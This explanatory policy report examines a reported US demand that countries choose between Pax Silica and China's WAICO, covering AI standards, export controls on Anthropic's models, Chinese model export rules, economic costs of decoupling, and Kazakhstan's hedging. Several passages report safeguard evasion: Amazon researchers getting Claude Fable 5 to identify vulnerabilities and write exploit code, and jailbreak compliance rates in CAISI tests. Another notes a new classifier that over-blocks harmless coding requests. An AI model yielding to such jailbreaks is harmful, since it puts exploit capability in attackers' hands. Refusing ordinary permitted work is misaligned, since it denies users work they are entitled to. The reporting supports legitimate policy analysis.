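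TD-SCDMA, a Chinese standard for third-generation mobile networks, offers a check on the argument. The ITU accepted it as one of several international options in 2000, and China Mobile, the country's largest operator, launched it in 2009. Phones needed special chips to use it, so the choice of handsets was poor. The standard was hardly used outside China. Huawei and ZTE were building networks worldwide in those years, but the equipment they sold abroad mostly followed the standards foreign operators already used. For the next generation, Chinese companies joined the common international standard and built their preferred radio method into it.

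Chinese infrastructure therefore does not automatically spread Chinese standards. Customers abroad wanted phones that worked with everyone else's, and Chinese suppliers provided them. Blablová's argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because most buyers will never inspect the behaviour built into a model. Users can change that behaviour, though. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. Retraining takes skill and money, so a small government agency may well keep the defaults.

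Safety testing could become the most important of those defaults. Blablová cited studies finding that some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. In 2025 tests by CAISI, a US government body, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI has an interest in the result, however, and newer models may behave differently. Blablová also suggested that WAICO could push Chinese developers towards stricter testing, which would make their models safer everywhere.

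Michael Caster, who runs the China programme at the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, is more worried about what the standards would permit. In the same CEIAS collection, he argued that China's approach gives states control over information and is largely unconstrained by international human rights law. WAICO could have an effect without replacing existing bodies. It could train officials and set standards, and its members could then promote the same approach in more influential organisations. Hárs found that none of the early statements on WAICO discussed human rights, beyond references to safe use.

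Caster's concern is more concrete because each participating country has an equal vote in ISO and IEC. China lost the WAPI ballot because most other national bodies preferred the IEEE method. If the 37 WAICO members trained together and sent delegates, they could change a close result. Many of these members do not currently send experts to SC 42, and WAICO membership does not oblige them to vote with China.

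The ITU may be the easier place for China to win support, because its members are governments and almost every government belongs. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often turn ITU standards into national policy because they lack the resources to write their own. The American demand would not prevent this, because a country that refused to leave WAICO would keep its ITU vote. Washington would also have less contact with the officials who cast that vote.

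## Would countries lose access to the most capable AI models?

The draft letter would not by itself cut any country off from the most capable AI models. Washington has cut off foreign users once, in June 2026, and the order applied to all of them, including those in its closest allies. Countries that lost American models could fall back on Chinese open-weight ones, which nobody can take back once they are downloaded. But the largest of these need costly chips, and Beijing has proposed export controls on China's best models, with easier terms for WAICO members.

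### How the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

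On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

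Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce exempted selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos. About 100 organisations were exempted, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale worldwide the next day.

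The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic disputed how dangerous the flaw was. In its tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could have got from a Chinese model.

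Membership of Pax Silica had no known effect on who lost or regained access. Users in Japan and the United Kingdom, two of the group's founders, lost access along with those in Indonesia and Brazil, and the first organisations to regain Mythos were American. WAICO did not exist until two weeks after the controls ended. Reuters' account of the draft letter, reprinted by TechCentral, does not list access to American models among the benefits of Pax Silica membership.

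### The legal basis and the doubts about it

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for something it could otherwise do without one. It has often sent such letters to stop American chip companies from supplying particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never before sent one that covered every foreigner.

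The June letter relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations let it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

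Mayer Brown's lawyers raised three doubts:

- A model may not count as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and Commerce did not identify what that something was.
- Using a model over the internet may not be an export. The model stays on its server and the customer receives only the answers. BIS had told companies the same about remote access to software in three opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.
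- The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but Commerce used it to require licences for users from all of them.

The lawyers did accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. They also offered a narrower reading: Commerce wanted to control only what these two models could do in a cyberattack and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

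An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, so the courts may never settle these questions. An order against WAICO members would raise them again. The military intelligence rule might support a ban on users in Russia, but it would be hard to extend to users in Brazil or Malaysia.

A weak legal case would not help foreign customers much in the short run, because they would lose the model on the first day and might wait months for a ruling. In June they got it back because Anthropic satisfied the Commerce Department, without court intervention.

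### Why Anthropic could not screen by nationality

Most business customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. Each request carries a key that identifies the customer's account. The developer can usually estimate where the request came from, but it cannot see the citizenship of the person who typed it.

Requests to AI models often come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies affected by the order, notes that businesses build models into sales software, coding tools and autonomous agents that send requests automatically. Suppose a Brazilian analyst at a bank in Chicago asks the bank's internal chatbot a question, and the chatbot forwards it to Fable. Anthropic would see a request from an American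 bank, but under the June order it would still have needed a licence to answer the Brazilian analyst.

Reddie, who studies security policy at the University of California, Berkeley, traces the difficulty to export law, which deals with things that cross borders. When a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, lawyers call it a "deemed export". The rule makes sense for blueprints, which a company hands to people it knows, but it is much harder to apply to a service with millions of users. Reddie also suggests that Anthropic may have had a political reason to shut off the models for everyone.

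If the United States chose linkage, it would find it easier to cut off a list of countries than it was to cut off all foreigners in June. AI companies already refuse service by location, so they could block users in WAICO members within days without affecting American customers. That would avoid most of the disruption at home that made the June order so awkward. Some of the blocked users would regain access through foreign subsidiaries, resellers or software that hides their location.

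### How access can shrink without an export order

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), OpenAI received no export order in June, but the government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but quotes an announcement that the model would go first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names the government knew. The developer called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks.

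Foreign governments can do little to challenge an informal request. They can read an export rule, apply for a licence and complain if Commerce refuses, but a partner list has no published criteria, and an organisation may never learn why it was left off. Washington could use such lists to favour organisations in Pax Silica countries without changing any regulation. No one has reported that it does, although Anthropic was working with the government in June to give Mythos to more partners, including some abroad.

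OpenAI and Anthropic also set their own regional rules, and each publishes a list of the countries where it offers its services. China and Russia have been on neither list, while customers in WAICO members such as Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have been able to use both companies' models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by entities in places it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic can therefore refuse to serve a Chinese-owned factory in Malaysia while serving its Malaysian-owned competitors.

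The latest restriction affects both Americans and foreigners. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Customers keep access to the models already on sale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

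If Anthropic gives new models to selected partners during the pause, as it did with Mythos, being one of those partners will matter more than the customer's country. Reddie's wider concern is that companies are becoming gatekeepers for a strategic technology, and that their commercial interests may not match what the public needs. A dual-aligned state could also rely on a State Department promise of access only if the developer were willing to sell.

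### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

A country that lost American models would probably turn first to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai, Chinese developers that have all released open-weight models. Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific at the French bank Natixis, told CEIAS that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had shown that Chinese systems could approach frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices. She argued that cost and access matter more in much of the Global South than a slightly higher benchmark score.

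The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Kimi K3 came out about half a year later, so the gap may have changed. A seven-month lag matters a lot in cybersecurity, where a newer model may find flaws that an older one misses, but much less to a ministry that wants to translate documents or answer tax questions.

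The gap also depends on which American models foreign customers can buy. Epoch compared the best models from each country, but when American developers reserve their newest models for approved partners, the gap is smaller for everyone else.

Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thought American unpredictability would help Beijing. With the June controls on Anthropic's models in mind, she wrote that China "might seem a more stable, predictable, and cooperative partner". Governments in WAICO could plausibly see China that way, but it is less clear that Chinese policy is actually more dependable, because Beijing was already discussing limits on foreign access to its own models.

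García Herrero doubted that Chinese companies could afford to keep giving away their best models. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot charge much for it, and fierce competition within China pushes prices down further. She concluded that the companies might lack the financial strength to keep competing. A government that relies on free Chinese models therefore depends on someone continuing to pay for their training.

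### Beijing's plan to control its best models

Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. American models such as Mythos had made the authorities more concerned about protecting Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that companies reportedly warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls.

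The proposal that followed on 16 October was milder than the July reports had suggested. It would ban or restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, and the ministries of commerce and science took public comments on it until 15 November. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, already requires exporters to register any technology on the draft list and to state the recipient, destination country and intended use.

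According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), the restrictions would apply to a Chinese model if it needed more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models, even if it was small. Models trained on data that China classes as "important" would also face restrictions, whatever their size.

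The effect on a foreign user depends mostly on where the model runs. The table combines Stan's account with the commerce ministry's published answers to reporters.

| How a foreigner would get the model | Proposed Chinese treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or API | No export control |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No export control |
| By downloading new weights that a developer releases as open source | Automatic licence for the developer |
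| On a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| On the foreign customer's own computers, if the model is restricted and its weights are not public | Licence needed |
| In any way that transfers a model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |

China would therefore leave online use unrestricted and control transfers of the model itself. The United States did the reverse in June, when it treated online use as an export. The Chinese approach helps customers who only want cheap access to a model, but it does less for a government that wants to stop depending on a foreign supplier, because a Chinese company, or Beijing, could cut off online access as suddenly as Anthropic did.

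In principle, open-source releases would remain easy, because the ministry said it would issue automatic licences almost as soon as a company reported the export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says this could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while Beijing watched transfers more closely. A week later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately confirmed this.

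WAICO members would get better terms. The ministry promised "more convenience and support" (in translation) for technology exports that members need for training, sharing technology and making rules together. It gave no procedure and did not say that other countries would have to wait longer. Still, the written promise mildly links export treatment to membership, and when Beijing made it, no American official had publicly tied access to models to membership of either group. The promise also gives a country such as Uzbekistan, which wants both American and Chinese models, a practical reason to stay in WAICO.

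The ministry said the list was not aimed at any country. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, defended it as normal practice, since the United States, the EU and Japan also control technology exports. His point is fair, but it also gives countries a reason not to rely on China alone. The US and Chinese governments both now regard their best models as something to protect, and either could tighten its rules in a crisis.

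### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. To run it, a computer has to hold all of them in fast memory. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. At 4 bits each, the calculation is:

2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

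An Nvidia H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone need at least ten processors (1,400 / 141 = 9.93). The table shows how that number grows with more bits per parameter. The last column assumes the usual eight processors per server.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Fewest H200s | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 | 3 |
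| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 | 5 |

Ten processors would be too few in practice. Their 1,410 gigabytes of memory would leave only 10 once the model is loaded, and it needs more memory to keep track of each conversation. Two full servers are more realistic. Their 16 processors hold 2,256 gigabytes, leaving about 850 for users' work. At an assumed $35,000 each, the processors would cost $560,000, not including the rest of the servers, the electricity or the engineers.

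Many governments could afford that. Two servers might be enough for the staff of one ministry, though a service for the whole population would need many more copies of the model. A data centre with 2,000 H200s could run 125 copies. Countries with less money could choose a smaller model. One with 70 billion parameters needs 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a single processor, but it would be much less capable than Kimi K3.

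Neither Beijing nor Moonshot can recall weights that have already been downloaded. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public. Kimi K3 exceeds the proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters, but the rules would affect only its successors. A country worried about losing access could download several models now and store them cheaply, even before it had the chips to run them.

Washington doesn't control Chinese models, but it could block the chips needed to run them by refusing licences to WAICO members. However, sixteen processors is a tiny order, and a country that already owned a few hundred could keep running Kimi K3 for years. Its model would slowly fall behind, and the country would need newer weights from China to catch up, because training a comparable model itself would take thousands of processors.

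## How much would a split cost, according to economic models?

No economist appears to have modelled the draft letter. The available estimates come from studies of much wider splits, in which rival blocs stop much or all of their trade with each other, so they give a range of possible damage rather than a forecast. Estimated losses run from under 1% to around 5% of national income if the split covers only high-technology goods, and reach 12% in some regions if it covers all trade. Countries that keep trading with both sides often gain a little, but a strict enough demand to choose would end that gain.

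### How a trade model turns lost imports into lost income

In many standard trade models, when trade with the outside world becomes harder, the change in a country's real income (what its income can buy) depends on two things: the share of its spending that goes on domestic goods, and how easily buyers can replace imports. The economists Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare published this simple result in 2012. Góes and Bekkers (2023) use it as the starting point for a more complicated model in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*.

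Real income after ÷ real income before = (new domestic share ÷ old domestic share)^(−1/ε)

The symbol ε stands for how easily buyers can replace imports. If ε is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of importing reduces imports by about 5% compared with purchases of domestic goods. If ε is 2, the same rise reduces them by only about 2%, because buyers have few good alternatives.

As an invented example, suppose a country spends 70% of its money on domestic goods, and new trade barriers raise that share to 75%. The ratio of the new share to the old is 0.75 / 0.70 = 1.071.

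- If ε is 5, real income changes by a factor of 1.071^(−1/5) = 0.986, a loss of about 1.4%.
- If ε is 2, the factor is 1.071^(−1/2) = 0.966, a loss of about 3.4%.

A given shift from imports to domestic goods costs more when the imports are hard to replace, because buyers give up things they badly wanted. A trade barrier would also cause a smaller shift when imports are hard to replace, so a country whose imports hardly fall may still bear a cost.

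### Why a missing chip can cost more than the formula shows

The simple formula treats the economy as if it made one kind of product, but factories need many inputs at once, and a shortage of one can leave the others idle. A modern car contains 1,000 to 3,000 chips, according to ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026). Suppose a carmaker plans to build 100 cars that sell for $30,000 each, with $600 worth of chips in each car. If a fifth of the chips don't arrive and nothing can replace them, a $12,000 shortage of chips prevents the sale of 20 cars worth $600,000.

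Chip shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic slowed production of cars and consumer electronics and cost the world economy billions of dollars in output, according to ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026).

In *Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model*, Serfaty and Stumpner (2026), two economists at France's central bank, extend the formula to cover such inputs. They do a similar calculation for every input each industry buys, then weight the results by how much the input matters to consumers, including as a part of other parts. They also cite earlier work that estimated the total US gain from trade at 4.5% of income without inputs, 9% with them, and 13% once the model allowed for inputs that are hard to replace.

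Even these models probably understate the importance of AI chips. Serfaty and Stumpner put all computers, electronics and optical equipment in one category, and assume that factories can switch fairly easily between countries within it. But one company in Taiwan makes most of the best AI processors, so the assumption fits them less well than it may fit keyboards.

Economists also disagree about how easily buyers can replace electronics in general. Góes and Bekkers set ε at 7.8 for electronic equipment. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, used 2.6 for a broader category that includes machinery. In the simple formula, the lower value alone makes the loss about three times as large.

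Most of these figures also describe the long run. Serfaty and Stumpner assume that wages and prices adjust freely and that nobody is unemployed, so their model leaves out the disruption of the first months. *The economic costs of supply chain decoupling*, a European Central Bank working paper by Attinasi, Boeckelmann and Meunier, adds short-run costs that arise because wages adjust slowly.

### What the studies estimate

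The table compares five estimates. The last is from the World Economic Forum report *Deepening Divides*, as described by the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

| Study | What the blocs stop trading | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Góes and Bekkers | Electronic equipment | Losses of 0.4% to 1.9% of real income |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues | Electronics, machinery and transport equipment | Losses of around 5% of GDP for many economies in some scenarios |
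| Serfaty and Stumpner | Nothing completely, but all trade between blocs costs 20% more | West loses 0.5%, East loses 1.1%, neutral countries gain 0.1% |
| Góes and Bekkers | Almost everything | West loses 1% to 8%, East loses 8% to 12% |
| World Economic Forum | Extreme scenario | World loses 6.4% of GDP, countries outside the blocs lose 10.7% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to the draft letter because they cover technology rather than all trade. They still assume far more disruption than the letter threatens, since the reported draft would not stop any shipment. Cerdeiro and colleagues raised trade barriers until at least 95% of the relevant high-tech trade disappeared, which in electronics meant quadrupling them.

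Cerdeiro and colleagues at the IMF added up three losses: countries sell less to each other, move workers and money into industries they are less good at, and learn less from foreign research. The last loss matters a great deal for the United States. The economists used patent and research data to estimate that foreign research had added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the leading technology countries between 2000 and 2013. They then assumed that rival blocs would learn nothing from each other for eight years.

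That assumption is too harsh for AI in late 2026. Researchers on both sides publish papers openly, and Chinese companies release models that anyone can download. Exclusion from Pax Silica would not stop either practice. But the IMF economists also left out some costs, including lower foreign investment and incompatible standards, which they thought could make a split very hard to reverse.

Góes and Bekkers, of the University of California, San Diego, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), model learning differently. In their model, companies get ideas from the foreign parts and machines they buy, so a country that loses its best suppliers also improves more slowly. They ran the model to 2040 for ten regions, with and without a split. When only electronics split, the damage mostly stayed within that industry, so the losses in the first row are much smaller than those in the fourth.

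Slower learning accounts for most of the loss in poorer regions. India would lose 1% to 2% of its income from the direct effects of a full split, and another 7% to 10% from slower learning. The strength of the learning effect was set by matching the model to economic growth between 2004 and 2019. The model allows for changes in the workforce and investment, but poorer countries also grew faster in those years for other reasons, such as better government policy. It may therefore overstate how much imports contributed to growth.

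The blocs in the model also differ from the real groups. Góes and Bekkers sorted countries by how they voted at the United Nations, which put India in the Eastern bloc with China and Russia. The study's largest losses are therefore partly those of a country that has since joined Pax Silica. Góes and Bekkers also tested the effect of switching blocs. Moving Latin America from the Western to the Eastern bloc roughly doubled its losses, or more, because it lost its most advanced suppliers.

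Serfaty and Stumpner estimate much smaller losses, partly because they assume lower trade barriers. But even when they cut off all trade between the blocs, world consumption falls by only about 0.8%. Their model has no learning, its Eastern bloc contains only China, Hong Kong, Russia and Belarus, and every other country outside the West can trade with both blocs.

The French study also shows that losses were two to four times larger when bans and paperwork raised the cost of trade than when tariffs raised it by the same amount, because tariffs bring in revenue. Refusing export licences brings in none, so linkage would be the more wasteful kind of barrier.

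The World Economic Forum's estimate is the most pessimistic for neutral countries. The economics consultancy NERA also puts the worldwide cost of a complete split between East and West at $6.9 trillion. It says neutral countries would lose the most because trade makes up a larger share of their output, and it expects imports to fall by similar proportions in all three groups. In the French model, neutral countries instead import more from both blocs. NERA's study and the French one differ mainly on whether neutral countries would keep their access to both sides, which the draft letter puts in doubt.

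The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, has given a similarly large figure. The Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World reported her as saying that dividing the world into two trading blocs could cost up to 7% of global GDP in the longer term, with double-digit losses for developing countries.

These losses would be far larger than those from recent trade disputes. In October 2025, after that year's large US tariff increases, the IMF expected a cumulative loss of about 0.2% of world output by the end of 2026, compared with its forecasts a year earlier. That figure also includes the effects of other economic changes, some of which offset the tariffs.

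### Hu Qimu's warning

Qi and Yin reported in the state-run Global Times that Hu Qimu had warned of higher supply-chain costs. Hu argued that the US and Chinese economies complement each other. American companies invest heavily in algorithms, but they can earn that money back only if factories and other businesses use them. China has a huge manufacturing sector that could use AI.

The models support Hu on the direction of the effect, since both China and the United States lose when trade between them becomes more costly. His argument about customers is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic already don't offer their models in mainland China, so they would lose little there if other countries had to choose. Hu blamed only Washington, but Beijing has also raised costs by holding back imports of American chips and restricting mineral exports.

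### Do countries in the middle gain?

Some countries have benefited from the rivalry so far. When the United States buys less from China, a country such as Vietnam can buy Chinese parts, assemble them and sell the finished product to American customers. Economists call such countries connectors.

*Changing Global Linkages* (2024), by Gopinath, Gourinchas and two colleagues, found that since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, trade between rival blocs had fallen by about 12% and foreign direct investment by about 20%, relative to flows within the blocs. It also found that non-aligned countries were increasingly connecting the two sides, which had not happened in the early Cold War. This probably reduced the harm to the world economy, but it also meant that American buyers still depended on China, though less directly.

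Later work partly supports this account. *Global Supply Chain Reallocation and Shift under Triple Crises* (2025) examined the main trading partners of the United States and China between 2016 and 2023. Many at first became assembly hubs between the two powers, but results varied by country, and some faced new constraints as well as opportunities.

*AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that a divided world economy slows the spread of AI. But it also finds that countries with trade and technology links to several partners could do better than if there had been no split. The paper focuses on the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, a region that includes Pax Silica members such as the UAE and WAICO members such as Algeria. For countries there to gain, their governments would need to lower the cost of trading AI products and build up local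 skills and infrastructure.

Two of the models compare a world where other countries can trade with both sides with one where they cannot. The table shows the percentage changes for selected countries. The figures from Cerdeiro and colleagues are for a US–China split in high technology and include only the cost of shifting resources between industries. Those from Serfaty and Stumpner are for a 20% rise in the cost of all trade between the blocs.

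| Country | Cerdeiro and colleagues: others trade with both | Others must choose | Serfaty and Stumpner: neutral countries stay neutral | Neutral countries join the East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| China | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| South Korea | +0.1 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −3.2 |
| Malaysia | +0.4 | −1.5 | not listed | not listed |
| Vietnam | 0.0 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −5.6 |
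| Mexico | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −3.9 |
| Brazil | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Forcing others to choose hurts most countries, including the United States. American losses nearly double in the first model. They roughly triple in the second, though that is because all the neutral countries join China's side.

The modeled effect on Mexico depends heavily on which side it joins. The IMF economists assumed that each country would join the power it traded with most. For Mexico that is the United States, where it would face less Chinese competition. In the French scenario, Mexico joins the East and loses its best market.

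The IMF rule works badly for South Korea and Japan. It puts them in the Chinese bloc because they trade more with China, even though both helped to found Pax Silica. Their losses in that model come largely from being cut off from the United States, but the risk they face is being cut off from China. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) is a better guide to South Korea's risk, as it estimates what would happen if two countries stopped all trade with each other. It estimates that South Korea would lose 5.6% of its economic activity without trade with China, while China would lose 0.9%.

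### When would an exclusivity rule end the gain?

A rule about membership alone would leave a connector's business intact. A rule about licences or parts could end it.

Suppose a factory in Malaysia buys $70 million of American processors and $20 million of Chinese components, and sells the finished servers for $100 million. It has $10 million left for wages, other costs and profit. All the figures are invented.

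| American rule | Effect on the factory | Left for wages, other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia cannot join Pax Silica while it is in WAICO | None | $10 million |
| The servers may not contain Chinese components | Replacements cost $25 million | $5 million |
| No licences for American processors while Malaysia is in WAICO | Production stops | $0 |

Even the harshest of these rules would end the gain only for products that need American technology. Malaysia could still sell furniture or palm oil to both powers. It would lose its role as a connector entirely only if it had to cut most of its trade with one side, which the reported draft does not require.

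Many countries could not afford to obey such a demand. *Economic Power in International Trade* puts Vietnam's loss from ending all trade with China at 11.5% of its economic activity, and Mexico's from ending trade with the United States at 10.9%. The largest loss any single partner could impose is 1.0% for the United States and 1.4% for China. Both powers can therefore threaten smaller countries at much less risk to themselves.

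The models offer some support for the American strategy. In Serfaty and Stumpner's model, neutral countries that have to pick a bloc all eventually join the American side. The model's Western core is the more valuable market because it produces 57% of world output, against 21% for the Eastern core. Countries such as Mexico and Morocco join first, which makes the bloc larger and attracts others. The process takes eight rounds, and the countries nearest China join last.

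That result holds only if countries cannot stay neutral. The French economists found that neutral countries did better by joining neither bloc when they were free to choose, and that members of both blocs would also have a reason to leave and become neutral. This may help explain why Washington would want an exclusivity rule, since a bloc is hard to hold together if outsiders get most of the benefits without the costs. But the rule would change these incentives only if it restricted trade.

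Connectors can also lose their gains without any rule, if the rivalry gets bad enough. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) models countries that need foreign investment to obtain AI equipment, with political distance making that investment more expensive. In the model, connectors gain most when the world is moderately divided, because a slight division diverts little business to them and a severe one begins to break their own links to one side.

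Countries that are behind in AI lose more in this model than the leaders, because they rely on foreign money and technology to catch up. This suggests that they would also suffer most if the letter alone put investors off. The paper is less reliable on the chip industry (it places most advanced packaging in the Netherlands, when much of it is in Taiwan), but the point about investment doesn't depend on that.

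## How have countries with ties to both sides responded?

Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups, has not commented publicly on the draft letter and has kept signing AI agreements with American and Chinese partners. Uzbekistan, which belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica, said ten days after the Reuters story that it wanted technology from both countries. Both governments are hedging, or keeping useful ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either. By November 2026 this had done Kazakhstan no visible harm, but it was also hard to identify any benefit from belonging to both groups.

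### How Kazakhstan came to join both groups

Kazakhstan supported WAICO before Pax Silica existed. President Tokayev endorsed China's plan at a business meeting in Beijing in September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China's global AI cooperation plan*. Washington launched Pax Silica three months later. In between, Tokayev visited the White House, and Kazakhstan and the US signed deals worth about $17 billion. *Kazakhstan* (Kassenova, 2026), a study of the country's foreign policy, reports that these included $3.7 billion of partnerships with American technology companies such as Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle.

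On 25 June 2026, Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington. Madiyev said in the government's announcement that this would strengthen the country's role as a "reliable technology node" in AI supply chains. On 16 July, Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai.

Tokayev travelled to Shanghai for the AI conference that opened the next day. He stood at Xi's right for the group photograph, began his speech in Mandarin and spoke before two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, Assel Bitabar's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Tokayev offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana and its regional office for Central Asia. He also asked China to help make 2027 a year of joint AI projects, according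 to *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) on Akorda, the presidential website. WAICO's members were still setting up its governing bodies, so an early host could hope to have some influence on how it works.

The order of events weakens the American complaint a little. Washington admitted Kazakhstan to Pax Silica nine months after Tokayev had publicly backed WAICO, so American officials had reason to expect that Kazakhstan would join WAICO. Wilder Alejandro Sanchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, still thought Astana had miscalculated. He told Azattyq Asia, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Russian-language Central Asian service, that joining both groups was no mistake but that the Kazakh government had not expected Washington to draw a red line (*Pax Silica или WAICO*, 2026).

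### What each side supplies

The table sorts Kazakhstan's main AI projects by their stage in autumn 2026. It draws on accounts by RUSI and Kassenova, Alekeyev's column, Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026), The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting* (2026), and The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands Artificial Intelligence Network*.

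| Project | Foreign partner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two national supercomputers with H200 processors | Nvidia (US) | In use |
| AI licences for teachers | OpenAI (US) | In use |
| KazLLM and Sherkala, Kazakh-language models based on published weights | Meta (US) | Released |
| AlemLLM, a national language model | 01.AI (China) | In use |
| Mobile networks and cloud services | Huawei (China) | In use |
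| Data centres at Ekibastuz with 100,000 processors | Firebird and Nvidia (US) | Initial agreement signed, site under construction |
| Development of the same Ekibastuz site | Hengtong (China) | Basic principles agreed |
| Strategic partnership with the AI ministry | Huawei (China) | Signed |
| Cloud computing node in Astana | Google (US) | Agreed |
| AI platform for scientific research | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Agreed |
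| DeepBas, models for managing water | Chinese partners | In development |

Kazakhstan depends on the United States most for processors. RUSI notes that the country's first supercomputer started late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. Its partner on the project was Presight AI, an Abu Dhabi company, so buying through a friendly third country did not remove the need for American approval.

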